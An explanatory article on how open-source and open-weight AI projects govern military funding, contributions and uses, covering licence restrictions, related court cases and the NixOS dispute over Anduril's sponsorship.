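# How open-source and open-weight AI projects govern military funders, contributors and uses

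## What can an open-source project control?

Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. *Governance in Practice* (Oliveira, Conte and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90% of commercial software includes some. Armies, weapons makers and intelligence agencies use it too, on the same terms as everyone else. Some developers see no problem with this, while others want no tie to such users. The disagreement has divided communities such as that of NixOS, a Linux-based operating system, whose contributors fell out over sponsorship from the weapons maker Anduril. How much a project can do about such ties depends on who runs it and on the rights its developers have already granted in the licence.

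### Who runs a project

A contributor is anyone who adds something to a project, whether code, documentation or bug reports. Most contributors cannot change the official copy of the program directly. They submit a proposed change (a patch), which a maintainer reviews and then merges or rejects. A maintainer is someone who has the right to accept changes or is responsible for part of the project. Larger projects often add a steering committee for top-level decisions. For example, the steering committee of Crossplane, a tool for managing cloud services, sets the project's direction and decides how collaborators become maintainers. Oliveira and colleagues compared role descriptions across projects and found that the same title could carry quite different duties, so titles are a poor guide to power.

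Many projects have no committee. Most projects begin with one founder and stay under that founder's control, according to *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (2025), and founders decide what rights financial supporters get. The developers of Zellij, a terminal program, have put in writing that their "benevolent dictator for life" makes the large decisions about finances and collaboration and can veto the group as a last resort.

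Few open-source projects have written rules about money. Oliveira and colleagues searched 8,000 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, 1,000 under each of eight licences, for files with "governance" in the name. Only 54 projects had one with any content, and 7 of those files covered funding or payment. The real share of projects with rules must be higher, since the search missed anything on a foundation's website or in its bylaws. Even so, most projects probably have no written rules to consult when a controversial sponsor turns up.

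A project needs a legal entity to hold its money, and for many larger projects that is a foundation, usually a non-profit, which also holds the contracts and often the trademarks. Ouf and Hussein (2026), in *Open Source Is Not One Thing*, describe how foundations such as Apache, Linux and Eclipse set neutral rules so that competing firms can work together. Companies and philanthropies pay through grants, bounties, sponsorships and foundation memberships, according to *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2025), and some governments run their own funding programmes. Ouf and Hussein distinguish fourteen kinds of project, and contributors' power over sponsors varies between them. Debian, a Linux distribution, relies on volunteers and donations, and its members elect their leaders. Contributors can therefore try to vote out a sponsor at Debian, but not at GitLab, where one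 firm controls the product.

Companies also supply developers. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) counts 14,344 changes from 2,141 developers in the February 2026 release of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Those developers worked for at least 227 employers. Intel's employees wrote 11.1% of the changes and Google's wrote 7.7%, while developers known to have no employer wrote 3.9%. Another 9.8% came from developers whose employment Corbet could not determine. The share of changes written understates some companies' influence. Meta's employees wrote 2.6% of the changes but gave 11.8% of the sign-offs that maintainers add when they accept other people's work. A company can therefore gain considerable influence over a project by paying its maintainers' salaries, without donating anything to its foundation.

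### Any person, any purpose

The Free Software Foundation, an advocacy group that the programmer Richard Stallman founded, defines free software by four freedoms. Freedom 0, the promise at the centre of these disputes, is the freedom to run the program as you wish, for any purpose. It is older than the phrase "open source". Freedoms 1 to 3 cover studying and changing the program, passing on copies, and passing on changed versions. According to the foundation's *What is Free Software?*, freedom 0 covers any kind of person or organisation. The user's purpose counts, not the developer's, and users need not tell the developer what they are doing.

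The term "open source" was introduced in 1998 by people who wanted to keep the practices of free software without the connotations of that name, according to *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025). The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the Open Source Definition, which sets ten conditions that a licence must meet. Two of them preserve freedom 0. Under point 5, a licence "must not discriminate against any person or group of persons", and under point 6, it must not stop anyone from using the program "in a specific field of endeavor". A clause that excluded armed forces would therefore fail point 5, and a clause that prohibited use in warfare by anyone would fail point 6.

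Neither rule was written with armies in mind. The official reasoning, in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), is that software improves fastest when the widest range of people can take part, and that point 6 mainly protects commercial users. Bruce Perens, who wrote the definition, discussed political restrictions in an early commentary, *Analysis of the Open Source Definition*. The University of California, Berkeley, had released a program for designing electronics under a licence that barred the South African police from using it. Perens called the sentiment laudable under apartheid, but noted that the restriction remained after apartheid ended because people's own versions of the program had to carry it. Perens also wrote that open-source software must be equally usable by an abortion clinic and an anti-abortion organisation, and that the argument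 between them belongs in Congress.

Many states have export controls, laws that require permission to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. A developer must obey them. Under both definitions, an open-source licence may remind users of these laws but may not make obeying them a condition of use.

### The case for the promise and the case against it

Stallman gives the fullest defence of unrestricted use in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*. He starts with the practical problem that developers must rely on the state's courts to enforce a licence. When victims of American torture sued the US government, judges dismissed the cases on national security grounds, and Stallman expects a developer who sued over a "no torture" clause to fare no better. This argument applies most strongly to armies, because they are part of the state. It is weaker for private contractors,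 although Stallman thinks businesses with powerful lobbies can also escape enforcement.

Restrictions on use would also accumulate, because an operating system combines the work of a great many authors. If each could ban the uses they disliked, some programs could not be used to process meat, others pork, and others anything that is not kosher. Users would have to check the licences of hundreds of components before starting any task, and Stallman thinks most would give up and buy proprietary systems. His last argument is moral. He holds that someone who sells pens has no business dictating what people write with them, even though somebody will use one to write an order for torture. Stallman, who is not a pacifist, would also oppose a "no military use" clause on its merits, and has backed efforts to move armies to free software so that they can check it for back doors.

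Coraline Ada Ehmke, a software developer, rejects the comparison with pens. In September 2019 it came out that the software company Chef had a contract with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, and Ehmke responded with the Hippocratic License. It adapts the MIT licence, which requires little beyond attribution, to forbid uses that violate the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. According to the launch site, "there is no neutral position", and people who build systems that others turn into weapons share the responsibility. In *A Six-Month Retrospective on Ethical Open Source*, Ehmke (2020) wrote that "Software freedom must not come before human freedom." Hackcurio's *Free and Open Source* recalls an earlier form of this complaint from the scholar Andrew Ross, who in 2006 heard in the movement "voices proclaiming freedom in every direction, but justice in none".

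Perens objected that ideas of what is ethical change with time, place and person. Ehmke recalled on LeadDev, a site for software engineers, that she took the objection seriously and tied the licence's next version to the UN declaration so that the standard would not depend on one developer's taste. Russell Nelson complained on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list that such licences let people run software only if the author thinks they are good. Ehmke (2020), in *Ethical open source licensing*, called this a slippery-slope fallacy, since no ethical licence she knew of allowed such arbitrary judgements. She and an ally stood for the Initiative's board in March 2020 and lost, with the support of 35% of the voting members. Adoption of licences like hers has stayed fairly limited, according to The Turing Way's *Ethical Source*, and they do not count as open source under either definition.

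The UN declaration partly answers Perens, but not Stallman's point about courts, at least where the user is a government. The argument from complicity, however, does not depend on winning a lawsuit. A developer who withholds permission has not consented to the army's use of the software, even if the army uses it anyway. Stallman also agrees with the other camp that developers may choose which features to write, and owe nobody a feature that lends itself to uses they disapprove of.

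That choice helps little with general-purpose software because of the problem of dual use. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military (or otherwise harmful) applications. A packaging tool, for example, bundles a piece of software with everything it needs and installs it identically on every machine. A hospital can use it to keep the same version of its records system on every ward, and a drone maker can use it to put the same flight software on every aircraft. Both need the same features, so the maintainers have no military part to leave out, and any bug they fix for the hospital is also fixed for the drone maker.

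### Money, code, office and use

Freedom 0 gives people the right to run a project's software for any purpose, but no claim on the project itself. The Free Software Foundation explains in the notes on its definition that the freedom to publish a changed version is not a right to take part in someone else's development work. Neither the Free Software Definition nor the Open Source Definition obliges a project to accept a donation or offer anyone a seat on a committee. Maintainers can therefore refuse a weapons maker's money and patches, and their software remains fully open source.

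Disputes over military ties go wrong when people argue about several questions at once. One is whose donations, sponsorships and memberships the project accepts. Another is whose patches the maintainers merge. A third is who may serve as a maintainer or committee member, and whether anyone with a military employer must withdraw from votes that involve a conflict of interest (recusal). The last is what people do with the software. A contributor who wants the project "out of the arms business" may mean any of these, and settling one doesn't settle the others. If the project refuses an arms company's sponsorship, the company's engineers can still send patches and stand for election, and the company can still put the software in a missile.

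The tools divide along the same lines:

| Tool | Money | Code | Office | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | No | No | No | Only with a use restriction, and then the software is no longer open source |
| Sponsorship rule | Yes | No | No | No |
| Steering committee | Yes, if it controls the budget | Yes, by setting policy | Yes, through election and recusal rules | No |
| Code review | No | Yes | No | Only by leaving features out |
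| Trademark | No | No | No | Only the name on changed versions |
| Fork | In the new project | In the new project | In the new project | No |

The last column is nearly empty, and its entries are weaker than they look. The Free Software Foundation explains that a maintainer could write code that refuses certain inputs without breaching freedom 0, but only because users are free to remove the obstacle. Trademarks give a project slightly more control. Point 4 of the Open Source Definition allows a licence to require that changed versions carry a different name. Perens gave the example of Netscape, which could keep the name Netscape Navigator while free versions were called Mozilla or something else. A project can use such a rule to keep its name off a weapons maker's modified copy, but the copy stays legal.

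A fork is a separate project that starts from a copy of an existing one. Freedoms 1 and 3 and point 3 of the Open Source Definition guarantee the right to make one, so unhappy contributors can start their own version without anyone's consent. Arms companies have the same right. They can also keep their changes private and not disclose that they exist, so a project's maintainers may not know that a military version is in service.

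### Open source, open-source AI and open weights

AI models complicate the vocabulary. What a model has learned in training sits in its parameters, or weights, a very large set of numbers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence. With them, a user can run the model on their own machines and adjust it by further training, known as fine-tuning. (Some writers use the term more narrowly, for models without use restrictions.)

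For ordinary software, both definitions treat source code as the form in which a programmer would prefer to make changes. Nobody edits weights by hand, so AI models needed a different standard. In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative recalls that nobody had a clear answer when it took up the question. Its definition requires developers to release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Users must also have the familiar freedoms, including use for any purpose without asking permission. Even "Open Source weights" must come with the data information and the code.

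Critics find this too lenient. The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2024) argued in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that the training data is a neural network's real source code, so a definition that lets developers describe some of the data instead of releasing it makes no sense. The Initiative replies that open-source AI should also be possible in fields where the law prevents sharing the data, a point Schneier partly accepts. Few prominent developers meet even the lenient standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the definition requires. But a public consortium in Switzerland has released a national model with its weights, data and training code.

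A model can fall short of open source in two unrelated ways. Its developer may withhold the data and code, which limits what others can study and rebuild, or may restrict how others use the model. Many models under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licences are released without their data and code but have no use restrictions. Meta's Llama is released without its data and code and also has use restrictions.

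McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, counted licences on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Of the nearly 650,000 models with a licence, 61.5% had an ordinary open-source one and 12.1% had one with use restrictions. Licences with use restrictions were little used for software outside Ehmke's circle, but by 2025 Meta, Google and DeepSeek backed them for models.

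The other tools work much less well for models. The Open Source Initiative points out that outsiders who have only the weights can do little more than fine-tune their own copies. Developers therefore receive few patches that they could refuse. Usually one company pays for the training and sets the terms, and no elected committee oversees it. Disputes over military ties to open-weight models are therefore mostly about use, which open-source projects have the least power to control.

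## Can an open-source licence forbid military use?

A developer can ban military use in a licence, but the software then no longer counts as open source. Developers have been adding moral restrictions to licences since at least 2002. No court is known to have enforced one against an army or a weapons maker. Whether a court would do so depends on the ban's wording, who broke it and who holds the copyright.

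### Conditions and promises

Copyright gives a program's author the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute it. Anyone else needs permission, which a licence grants. Some licence terms are conditions, which limit the permission itself. Suppose a licence lets people copy a program only if they keep the author's name on it. Someone who removes the name and copies the program infringes copyright, because they had no permission. Other terms are promises, which lawyers call covenants. Someone who breaks a promise still had permission to copy, so the author can sue only for breach of contract.

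The best-known ruling on the difference between a condition of an open-source licence and a contractual promise is the Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed a project whose program, DecoderPro, let model railway enthusiasts set up the chips in their trains. Matthew Katzer's firm copied parts of DecoderPro into a rival product without the authors' names, the copyright notices or the description of changes that the licence required. The trial court refused to order the firm to stop because it thought the licence so broad that Katzer could at most have broken a contract. The appeals court set that decision aside and sent the case back. It reasoned that the licence allowed people to copy and change the files "provided that" they met its terms, and that under California law those words usually create a condition.

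The difference matters because free software has no price. Damages for breach of contract generally cover only the loss that the breach caused, and both sides in Jacobsen's case admitted that this loss might be impossible to calculate. Under copyright law, a court can also order the infringer to stop (an injunction). In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the Ninth Circuit noted that copyright owners can also claim the infringer's profits or up to $150,000 per work, and can sue downstream infringers with whom they have no contract.

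The same ruling makes a ban on military use harder to enforce. Blizzard forbade players of its online game World of Warcraft to use bots, programs that play the game for them, and MDY sold one. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California and other western states, held that players who used the bot breached their contract but did not infringe copyright. Breaking a licence term is infringement only if the conduct involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. In an example the court took from an earlier case, a publisher lets a reader make one copy of a book but forbids them to read the last ten pages. A reader who reads them anyway only breaches the contract, because copyright does not cover reading. Without this limit, the court reasoned, software companies could turn any conduct they disliked into infringement.

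A licence that bans military use would probably be harder to enforce against an army that runs the program on its own computers than against a weapons maker that installs it in missiles and sells them. The weapons maker is copying and distributing the program, while the army is mainly using it. This is a guess based on court cases about model trains and a video game.

### "Good, not Evil"

The programmer Douglas Crockford helped make JSON one of the most widely used data-exchange formats on the internet. In 2002 he released his JSON code under the MIT licence with one added sentence, "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil", but did not define "Good" or "Evil". SPDX's standard catalogue of licences lists these terms as the *JSON License*.

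IBM's lawyers took the sentence seriously enough to ask Crockford for an exemption. According to VICE's *Open Source Devs Reverse Decision to Block ICE Contractors From Using Software*, he gave permission for "IBM, its customers, partners, and minions to use JSLint for evil", which satisfied the lawyers. JSLint is another of his programs.

Volunteers who package software for others had more trouble. In Red Hat's *Review Request*, from 2009, a reviewer for the Linux distribution Fedora classed the code as non-free because nobody could be sure of obeying the sentence. Changing "shall" to "should" would have solved this by making the requirement a suggestion, but Crockford had already declined to change the sentence. Debian's developers also treated the code as non-free. One of them, Bourg (2014), pointed out in *Bug#721072* that they could avoid the problem by using a version that Crockford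 had released under the Apache licence in 2006 for another project.

The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of projects, had tolerated the JSON License for years. Its head of legal affairs banned it in November 2016, although he noted that users had raised no real outcry. *JSON License and Apache Projects* (Jagielski, 2016) gives the lack of approval by the Open Source Initiative as the reason. Projects that had never used code under the licence could not start, and the others had until 30 April 2017 to replace or remove it. The licence's ban on evil use made a good deal of work for packagers and Apache projects, and there is no sign that it prevented any such use.

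### The GPU project's clause

The first well-known attempt to forbid military use came in August 2006 from GPU, a program that let people pool their computers' processing power. *New 'No Military Use' GPL For GPU* (Gasperson, 2006) reports that GPU's developers used a modified GNU General Public License (GPL). The GPL is the main copyleft licence, meaning that anyone who distributes a version of the software must do so on the same terms. The developers added a clause, based on the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, that barred users from modifying or running the program "to harm any human being" or from letting anyone come to harm through inaction.

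The clause did not mention armies, but Tiziano Mengotti, one of the two lead developers, told Gasperson that they were its target because open-source systems can steer warplanes and rockets. Boing Boing's *Adding Asimov's First Law to the GPL* (2006) pointed out that even someone who put the software in a pacemaker would break the licence if a bug made it fail. The developers admitted in the licence that it conflicted with point 6 of the Open Source Definition. Rene Tegel, the other lead developer, shared the sentiment but doubted that it belonged in a licence, and recalled that Allied armies had freed the Netherlands from the Nazis.

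Mengotti expected custom to enforce the clause more than courts would. He said almost all amateur radio operators obey the ban on using their equipment commercially. But other operators can overhear amateurs who break that rule, and the amateurs can lose their licences, whereas an army can run a program without outsiders knowing.

### Lerna's list

In August 2018 the developer Jamie Kyle, with the agreement of other lead developers, added a clause to the MIT licence of Lerna, a tool for managing packages of JavaScript code, that excluded 16 named organisations for "their collaboration with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement". The list included Microsoft, Palantir, Dell, Johns Hopkins University and the state colleges of Vermont.

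A list of barred organisations avoids arguments about the meaning of evil, but the licensing lawyer Heather Meeker thought the clause was a disaster, with the "most drafting mistakes in the least number of words". In *Open Source Project Closes as a Political Protest on Immigration, then Re-Opens*, Meeker (2018) asked whether a listed organisation that had not collaborated would still lose its licence, and what would happen to one legally required to cooperate. The words "shall not be granted" were also weak because US courts have read "shall grant" as a promise about the future rather than a grant, so it was unclear whether the clause took effect at once.

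Lerna's maintainer, Daniel Stockman, restored the MIT licence within 24 hours. Changelog's *Lerna license change, a follow up* includes his apology for having supported an "unenforceable" clause whose effect was "almost 100% negative". Stockman also removed Kyle from the project, citing past violations of its code of conduct. Kyle suspected that conversations with Microsoft employees had led to his removal, but Stockman denied this. Stockman told VICE that he thought ICE "monstrous" and wanted it abolished, but that a licence would neither abolish it nor hurt its contractors. He also concluded that a change of this kind needed more than the consent of several core contributors. The episode showed the weakness of Lerna's informal process and its reliance on one active maintainer.

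### The Hippocratic License

Ehmke's Hippocratic License began in 2019 as the MIT licence plus a ban on harm. The Organization for Ethical Source, a non-profit that Ehmke co-founded, released the much more elaborate version 3 in October 2021 after working with the Corporate Accountability Lab, a legal group. In the text reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Hippocratic License v3.0* (2021), the rights granted are "expressly made subject to" a list of ethical standards, and a later clause confirms that these are conditions, which leaves a court little room to treat them as mere promises.

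The basic text of the Hippocratic License does not ban military use. It forbids violations of the right to life "without lawful cause", which would leave room for an army that fights within the law. Projects that want to go further can add optional modules on subjects such as fossil fuels, mass surveillance and police contracts. The Military Activities module excludes any entity that "conducts military activities", along with its representatives, agents and attorneys, whatever they do with the program. An army would therefore have no permission to copy the software, which may avoid the limit that the Ninth Circuit set in the World of Warcraft case. The licence does not define "military activities", though it does define terms such as "Worker" and "Supply Chain".

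The Organization for Ethical Source tells people choosing the licence that if a court finds one clause unenforceable, the rest will survive. But the licence makes an exception for its ethical standards. If a court strikes down any part of them, the user loses all rights in the software. A peaceful company could therefore lose its licence because of a defect in a module that has nothing to do with its work, and a cautious legal department might refuse the software for that reason alone.

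The organisation calls the licence enforceable but concedes that it cannot be certain until a court has tested it. Its legal partner gives developers free advice but will not take cases to court for them. According to an earlier FAQ, preserved on alchemi.dev, the licence was believed to meet the Open Source Definition, but the current FAQ says it deliberately departs from that definition.

Figures on adoption are poor. The public repository for version 3 had 48 stars (a kind of bookmark) and eight forks in October 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *The Organization for Ethical Source*. These counts are a weak measure, since a project can copy the licence text without leaving a trace there, but they do not suggest wide use.

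### Changing the licence of an existing package

Most projects that argue about military users already have years of releases under an open-source licence. In a hypothetical example, fifty people have contributed to a program that works out how to pack goods into lorries. The maintainers want to exclude one user, a missile maker that uses it to ship parts.

If a program is under the GPL, its maintainers cannot forbid military use on their own, because the GPL obliges them to pass on other contributors' code without "further restrictions". Contributors or their employers normally own the copyright in the code they wrote, so in a project with fifty contributors, all fifty would have to agree to a new licence. If each had a 99% chance of answering and agreeing, the chance that all fifty did would be about 61%. With a 95% chance each, it would be about 8%. The maintainers would have to remove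 or rewrite the code of anyone who refused or could not be reached. Code from other projects can also prevent a licence change. Tidyverse, a family of data-analysis packages, had to leave some packages out of its move to the MIT licence because they included code under incompatible licences (*Re-licensing packages*, 2021).

A developer who owns all of a program's code has more freedom to add restrictions. The database company Neo4j released software under the AGPL, a close relative of the GPL, with an added commercial restriction known as the Commons Clause. The AGPL lets users remove further restrictions, and a rival did so. As the Open Source Initiative's *User beware* explains, a US district court did not accept that this right covered a restriction added by the owner. The case was on appeal at the Ninth Circuit when the Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support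 of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7* (2025) supported the users. If the district court's reading holds, two developers who wrote all of their program could add a no-military clause to such a licence and enforce it, while the fifty people who wrote the lorry program could do so only if they acted together.

The MIT licence is much less restrictive. Maintainers can add a clause forbidding military use to the next version without consulting anybody, because the licence allows people to redistribute the code on stricter terms. But Jaeger and Geiger point out in *Civil Software Licenses* that the clause covers only the new contributions, and the older code stays under MIT.

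Under either licence, the missile maker can keep using every version it already has. The Organization for Ethical Source tells developers that switching to its own licence does not affect people who received the software under the old one. Contributors cannot withdraw their code either. When someone asked Lerna to remove all his code in protest at the new clause, Meeker noted that he had no copyright grounds for the request because he had already licensed the code under MIT.

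The missile maker therefore loses only future updates. It can fix bugs itself or start a fork from the last open version, which anyone may redistribute. The change also hurts the maintainers' other users. Apache projects would have to stop using the new version, and Debian would keep it out of its main collection. A food charity that gets its software from Debian could also be stuck on the old version, without engineers like the missile maker's to fix bugs.

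### What counts as military use

If the missile maker stops running the lorry program and hires a haulage firm that also uses it for supermarkets, the program still helps to move missile parts, but its user is now a civilian business doing the same work for all its customers. A developer called Brian raised the same difficulty on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list, in *restricting the use of open source software*. In his example, a manufacturer uses the software to design a graphics card, which it sells to both the military and climate researchers. It is hard to say whether, or at what point, the manufacturer has broken the licence.

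Medicine makes the problem harder because an army field hospital treats wounded civilians and also returns soldiers to the front. Clauses with the same general purpose lead to different results in such cases. The table compares four of these clauses, read literally.

| Clause | Army field hospital | Private missile maker | Police force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU: no harm to any human being | Allowed, unless a patient comes to harm | Forbidden | Depends on the task |
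| BSD No Military License: not for use in any "military facility" | Probably forbidden | Allowed, if the factory is not a military facility | Allowed |
| Hippocratic License 3.0, military module: no entity that conducts military activities | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed by this module |
| Civil Clause: no weapons, no armed institutions | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The Civil Clause in the last row, by Bernhard Jaeger and Andreas Geiger, two AI researchers at the University of Tübingen, is the most careful attempt to define which uses to forbid. It bans building the software into weapons, and bans sale to or use by "entities legally authorized to initiate force against persons". It excludes whole institutions because unarmed equipment also supports weapons, as when a surveillance drone finds targets. The ban also covers police, intelligence services and private security firms. A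 company that makes both phones and warships may use the software in its phones, but nobody may then fit one of those phones into a warship. Researchers may use the software in military-funded object-recognition research, but the military funder may not use the resulting software.

The clause still does not define a weapon. Jaeger and Geiger think it is obvious in most cases what counts as one, and suggest asking the software's author about the rest. That may work for a program with one author, but fifty authors could give conflicting answers, and a firm's lawyers would have to consider the strictest.

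### Suing an army or its suppliers

Even if the clause covers the missile maker, the maintainers can enforce it only if they find out that the firm is using the new version of the lorry program. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, who proposed AI licences with use restrictions, warn in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022) that owners need a way to detect violations and must be ready to go to court or arbitration. Detection would be difficult here because nobody publishes a list of the programs on a missile maker's computers.

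The maintainers then have to work out whom to sue. In the United States, if the government infringes a copyright, the owner's only remedy is to claim money from it in the Court of Federal Claims. According to the procurement rules in *27.201-1 General*, this means no court can order the government to stop infringing, and the owner cannot sue a contractor that infringed with the government's authorisation or consent.

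The German company Bitmanagement sued the United States over the Navy's copying of its software for viewing naval bases in three dimensions. The licence let 20 people use the software at once, but the Navy made it accessible on more than 429,000 computers, and the tracking program that should have enforced the limit did not work. The court held that tracking was a condition of the licence, so the Navy's copying infringed copyright. Bitmanagement asked for about $85.9 million, or $200 for each copy. In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025), the Federal Circuit upheld an award of $154,400, the estimated price the two sides would have agreed on if they had negotiated a licence.

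The Navy's defeat shows that an ordinary licence dispute with a government can succeed. Stallman predicted dismissal in cases about torture and state secrets. Under the Navy case's reasoning about damages, though, authors of free software would get very little, because they charge nothing for a licence. The law also sets minimum damages, starting at $750 per work. If the lorry program's authors won against an army, they might collect $750, and the army could keep using the program.

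Suppliers are a more promising target. Jaeger and Geiger argue that armies mostly buy their weapons from companies, which do not necessarily share the state's legal protection. This is partly right for the United States. According to a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors*, the protection covers a contractor that had to use an invention to meet the government's specifications, but not one that chose it independently. The ruling it describes concerned patents, but the copyright rule has the same structure. A no-military clause therefore has its best chance in a US court against a supplier that chose the software itself. For example, a missile maker that picked the lorry program for its own convenience might face an ordinary copyright claim, with an injunction and the infringer's profits at stake.

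Jaeger and Geiger add that developers could sell separate licences to defence companies, so that a violation would cost the developers money. This strengthens the claim for damages, but only for developers willing to sell to weapons makers, because those with a conscientious objection cannot easily claim to have lost a sale they would have refused.

### Whether developers should try

In version 3 of the Hippocratic License, the Organization for Ethical Source extended Ehmke's argument that developers share responsibility for harmful uses, and tried to give rights to people whom other licences don't cover. Its terms let anyone sue if a licensee's supply chain harms them by breaching the licence's ethical standards, even if they never wrote or used the software. No court has yet decided whether a software licence can create such a right.

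In its FAQ, the Open Source Initiative answers the question of whether developers can stop "evil people" from using their programs with "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too." Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer, made much the same point as Perens on the Initiative's mailing list in *non-military use license* (2007): some people object to the military using their work and others object to gay people using it, so the Open Source Definition forbids all discrimination. Jaeger and Geiger reply that the law already stops evil people from doing most evil things, whatever the licence permits, so a licence only needs to address legal harm. They have a point, but people disagree most about legal uses of force, and the Initiative's rule exists to keep those disagreements out of licences.

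On the Free Software Foundation's side, Stallman also warns that using copyright to control what people do with a program stretches it dangerously. He asks whether readers would want books to come with conditions on how they may use the information in them. The Ninth Circuit's example of the last ten pages reflects much the same worry. If courts upheld ethical licences, the rule that let a pacifist programmer forbid bombing would also let a software company forbid criticism of its products.

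Jaeger and Geiger's case does not depend on winning in court. They argue that many people act in good faith and will respect an author's wishes without any threat, and that firms that do not will face higher costs. That seems plausible for a company with a cautious legal department, such as IBM, but much less so for an army at war. The free-software advocate who owns the blog k7r.eu doubts that someone who kills people would stick to a copyright licence.

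Some supporters accept all this and still want the clause. Russ Nelson, a pacifist and a founding board member of the Open Source Initiative, told Gasperson in 2006 that people who feel strongly about war sometimes do things they know to be ineffectual to show that they will not support it. Developers who want to make such a gesture lose least if they add the clause at the start of a project, to code that is entirely their own, because nobody then has to give up a licence they relied on and people who dislike the clause can use something else.

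## How do projects decide whose money to accept?

When Anduril offered to sponsor the NixOS project's conference in 2023, the project had no rule about who decided whether to accept a sponsor. The dispute that followed lasted eight months. By the end, the project had a sponsorship policy and its founder had left the board.

Eelco Dolstra created Nix, a tool for packaging and installing software, as part of his doctoral research in 2003. NixOS is the operating system based on it, and volunteers maintain Nixpkgs, the collection of packages that both use. In 2015 Dolstra co-founded the NixOS Foundation, a Dutch non-profit, to pay for servers and events. He wrote in *On community in Nix* (2024) that he never meant it to run the community. But the foundation held the money, and its board arbitrated conflicts. Alden (2024) reported in *A leadership crisis in the Nix community*, published by the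 Linux news site LWN, that the board had five voting members, with Dolstra as chair, and chose its own members without term limits. In LWN's *Comments on "A leadership crisis in the Nix community"* (2024), a reader pointed out that a Dutch foundation has no members or shareholders, so contributors had no formal way to overrule the board.

### The 2023 conference

Anduril became a sponsor of NixCon 2023 in August of that year. According to the NixOS Foundation, the volunteers who ran the conference considered the sponsorship, accepted it, and also accepted a talk by an Anduril employee. The volunteers who streamed the event decided not to distribute any talk that Anduril gave or that showed its branding. Few other people noticed the sponsorship until three days before the conference, when the project's marketing team announced it on social media and many contributors objected.

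The host, the Technical University of Darmstadt, then asked whether the sponsorship was compatible with its civil clause, a commitment that some German universities make to work only for peaceful purposes. The university gave the organisers four hours to fill in the paperwork. With 48 hours to go and many attendees already travelling, the organisers dropped Anduril because keeping it as a sponsor put the conference at risk. They had not decided that weapons makers were unacceptable as sponsors. The employee still gave the talk because, as a participant explained in the forum thread *NixCon 2023 Sponsorship Situation from the NixOS Foundation*, the problem was the advertising and not the subject.

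The NixOS Foundation promised a transparent sponsorship policy. One contributor suggested copying the Apache Software Foundation's, which roughly requires sponsors to be legal and committed to open source. Another replied that this left out ethics. The work then stalled, and on 2 January 2024 the board gave sponsorship guidelines a "Low" priority and kept them out of its first-quarter plans, according to its published minutes (NixOS Foundation, 2024).

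### Anduril returns

Four weeks later, the board again had Anduril on its agenda, this time as a sponsor of the first NixCon North America. The event was planned for 14 and 15 March 2024 in Pasadena, alongside SCALE, a large Linux conference that handled its finances. The board approved the sponsorship on 3 February. According to the minutes, it reasoned that the foundation "doesn't discriminate" and should go along with the local organisers. The minutes also record that people do not distinguish between the foundation and NixCon, so the board had reason to expect that the sponsorship would reflect on the whole project. A critic on the forum called the 2023 sponsorship an honest mistake and this one a deliberate decision.

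Anduril's sponsorship cost $5,000, according to the NixOS Foundation's *Notes 2024-03-13 (1660 UTC)* (2024). According to the same notes, the project had no sponsorship policy in 2023, so the board applied a proposed policy modelled on Apache's as an interim rule, and Anduril met it.

Contributors answered with NixOS Users Against MIC Sponsorship's *An Open Letter*, which gathered 232 signatures ("MIC" stands for military-industrial complex). The signatories assumed that the organisers would keep Anduril as a sponsor, although *The Nix Governance Crisis* (2024), a short account of the dispute, describes the letter as a request to retract the sponsorship. They asked the foundation to distance itself from the event and declare that it did not want Nix used to advertise the military-industrial complex. They also asked the marketing team to stay silent about the event, or at least about its military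 sponsors, and the organisers to stop presenting it as an official gathering and explain how they had reached their decision.

The letter's signatories objected only to money that buys publicity. They did not ask the project to refuse code from arms companies, and they took no position on donations. The letter also says that people with ties to the arms industry should be able to organise, speak at and attend NixCon, and that nobody should hold those ties against them.

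The organisers kept the sponsorship but made some concessions. They dropped promotional videos and the logos on screens during breaks, and the project stopped announcing Anduril on social media. Alden reports that Anduril was eventually dropped from the 2024 event too, but this seems to be a mistake, since the NixCon NA page still lists it as a gold sponsor.

The organisers gave conflicting accounts of whether the event had needed Anduril's money. At the 13 March meeting they said that it did not rely on Anduril. A month later, one of them wrote in the thread *NixOS Foundation Event Sponsorship Policy* that every sponsor had been indispensable. By that account, a month before the event the organisers had $24,000, just enough for the venue. Anduril and two other sponsors confirmed six days before it opened, and their money paid for snacks, drinks and signs. The conference would probably still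 have taken place without Anduril, but with less food.

### Code, but not money?

Dolstra set out his objections to excluding Anduril at a public meeting on 20 March, recorded in the NixOS Foundation's *Open Board Call* (2024). He asked why the project would accept a company's code but not its money. He thought that if the project began to exclude companies in one way, it would go on to exclude them in other ways, and would exclude companies outside the defence industry too. He said hobbyists could exclude whomever they liked, but a professional project could not. In his blog post of 26 April, Dolstra added that it was not for open-source developers "to decide whose views are valid", and that he would hold this opinion regardless of his company's involvement in the project.

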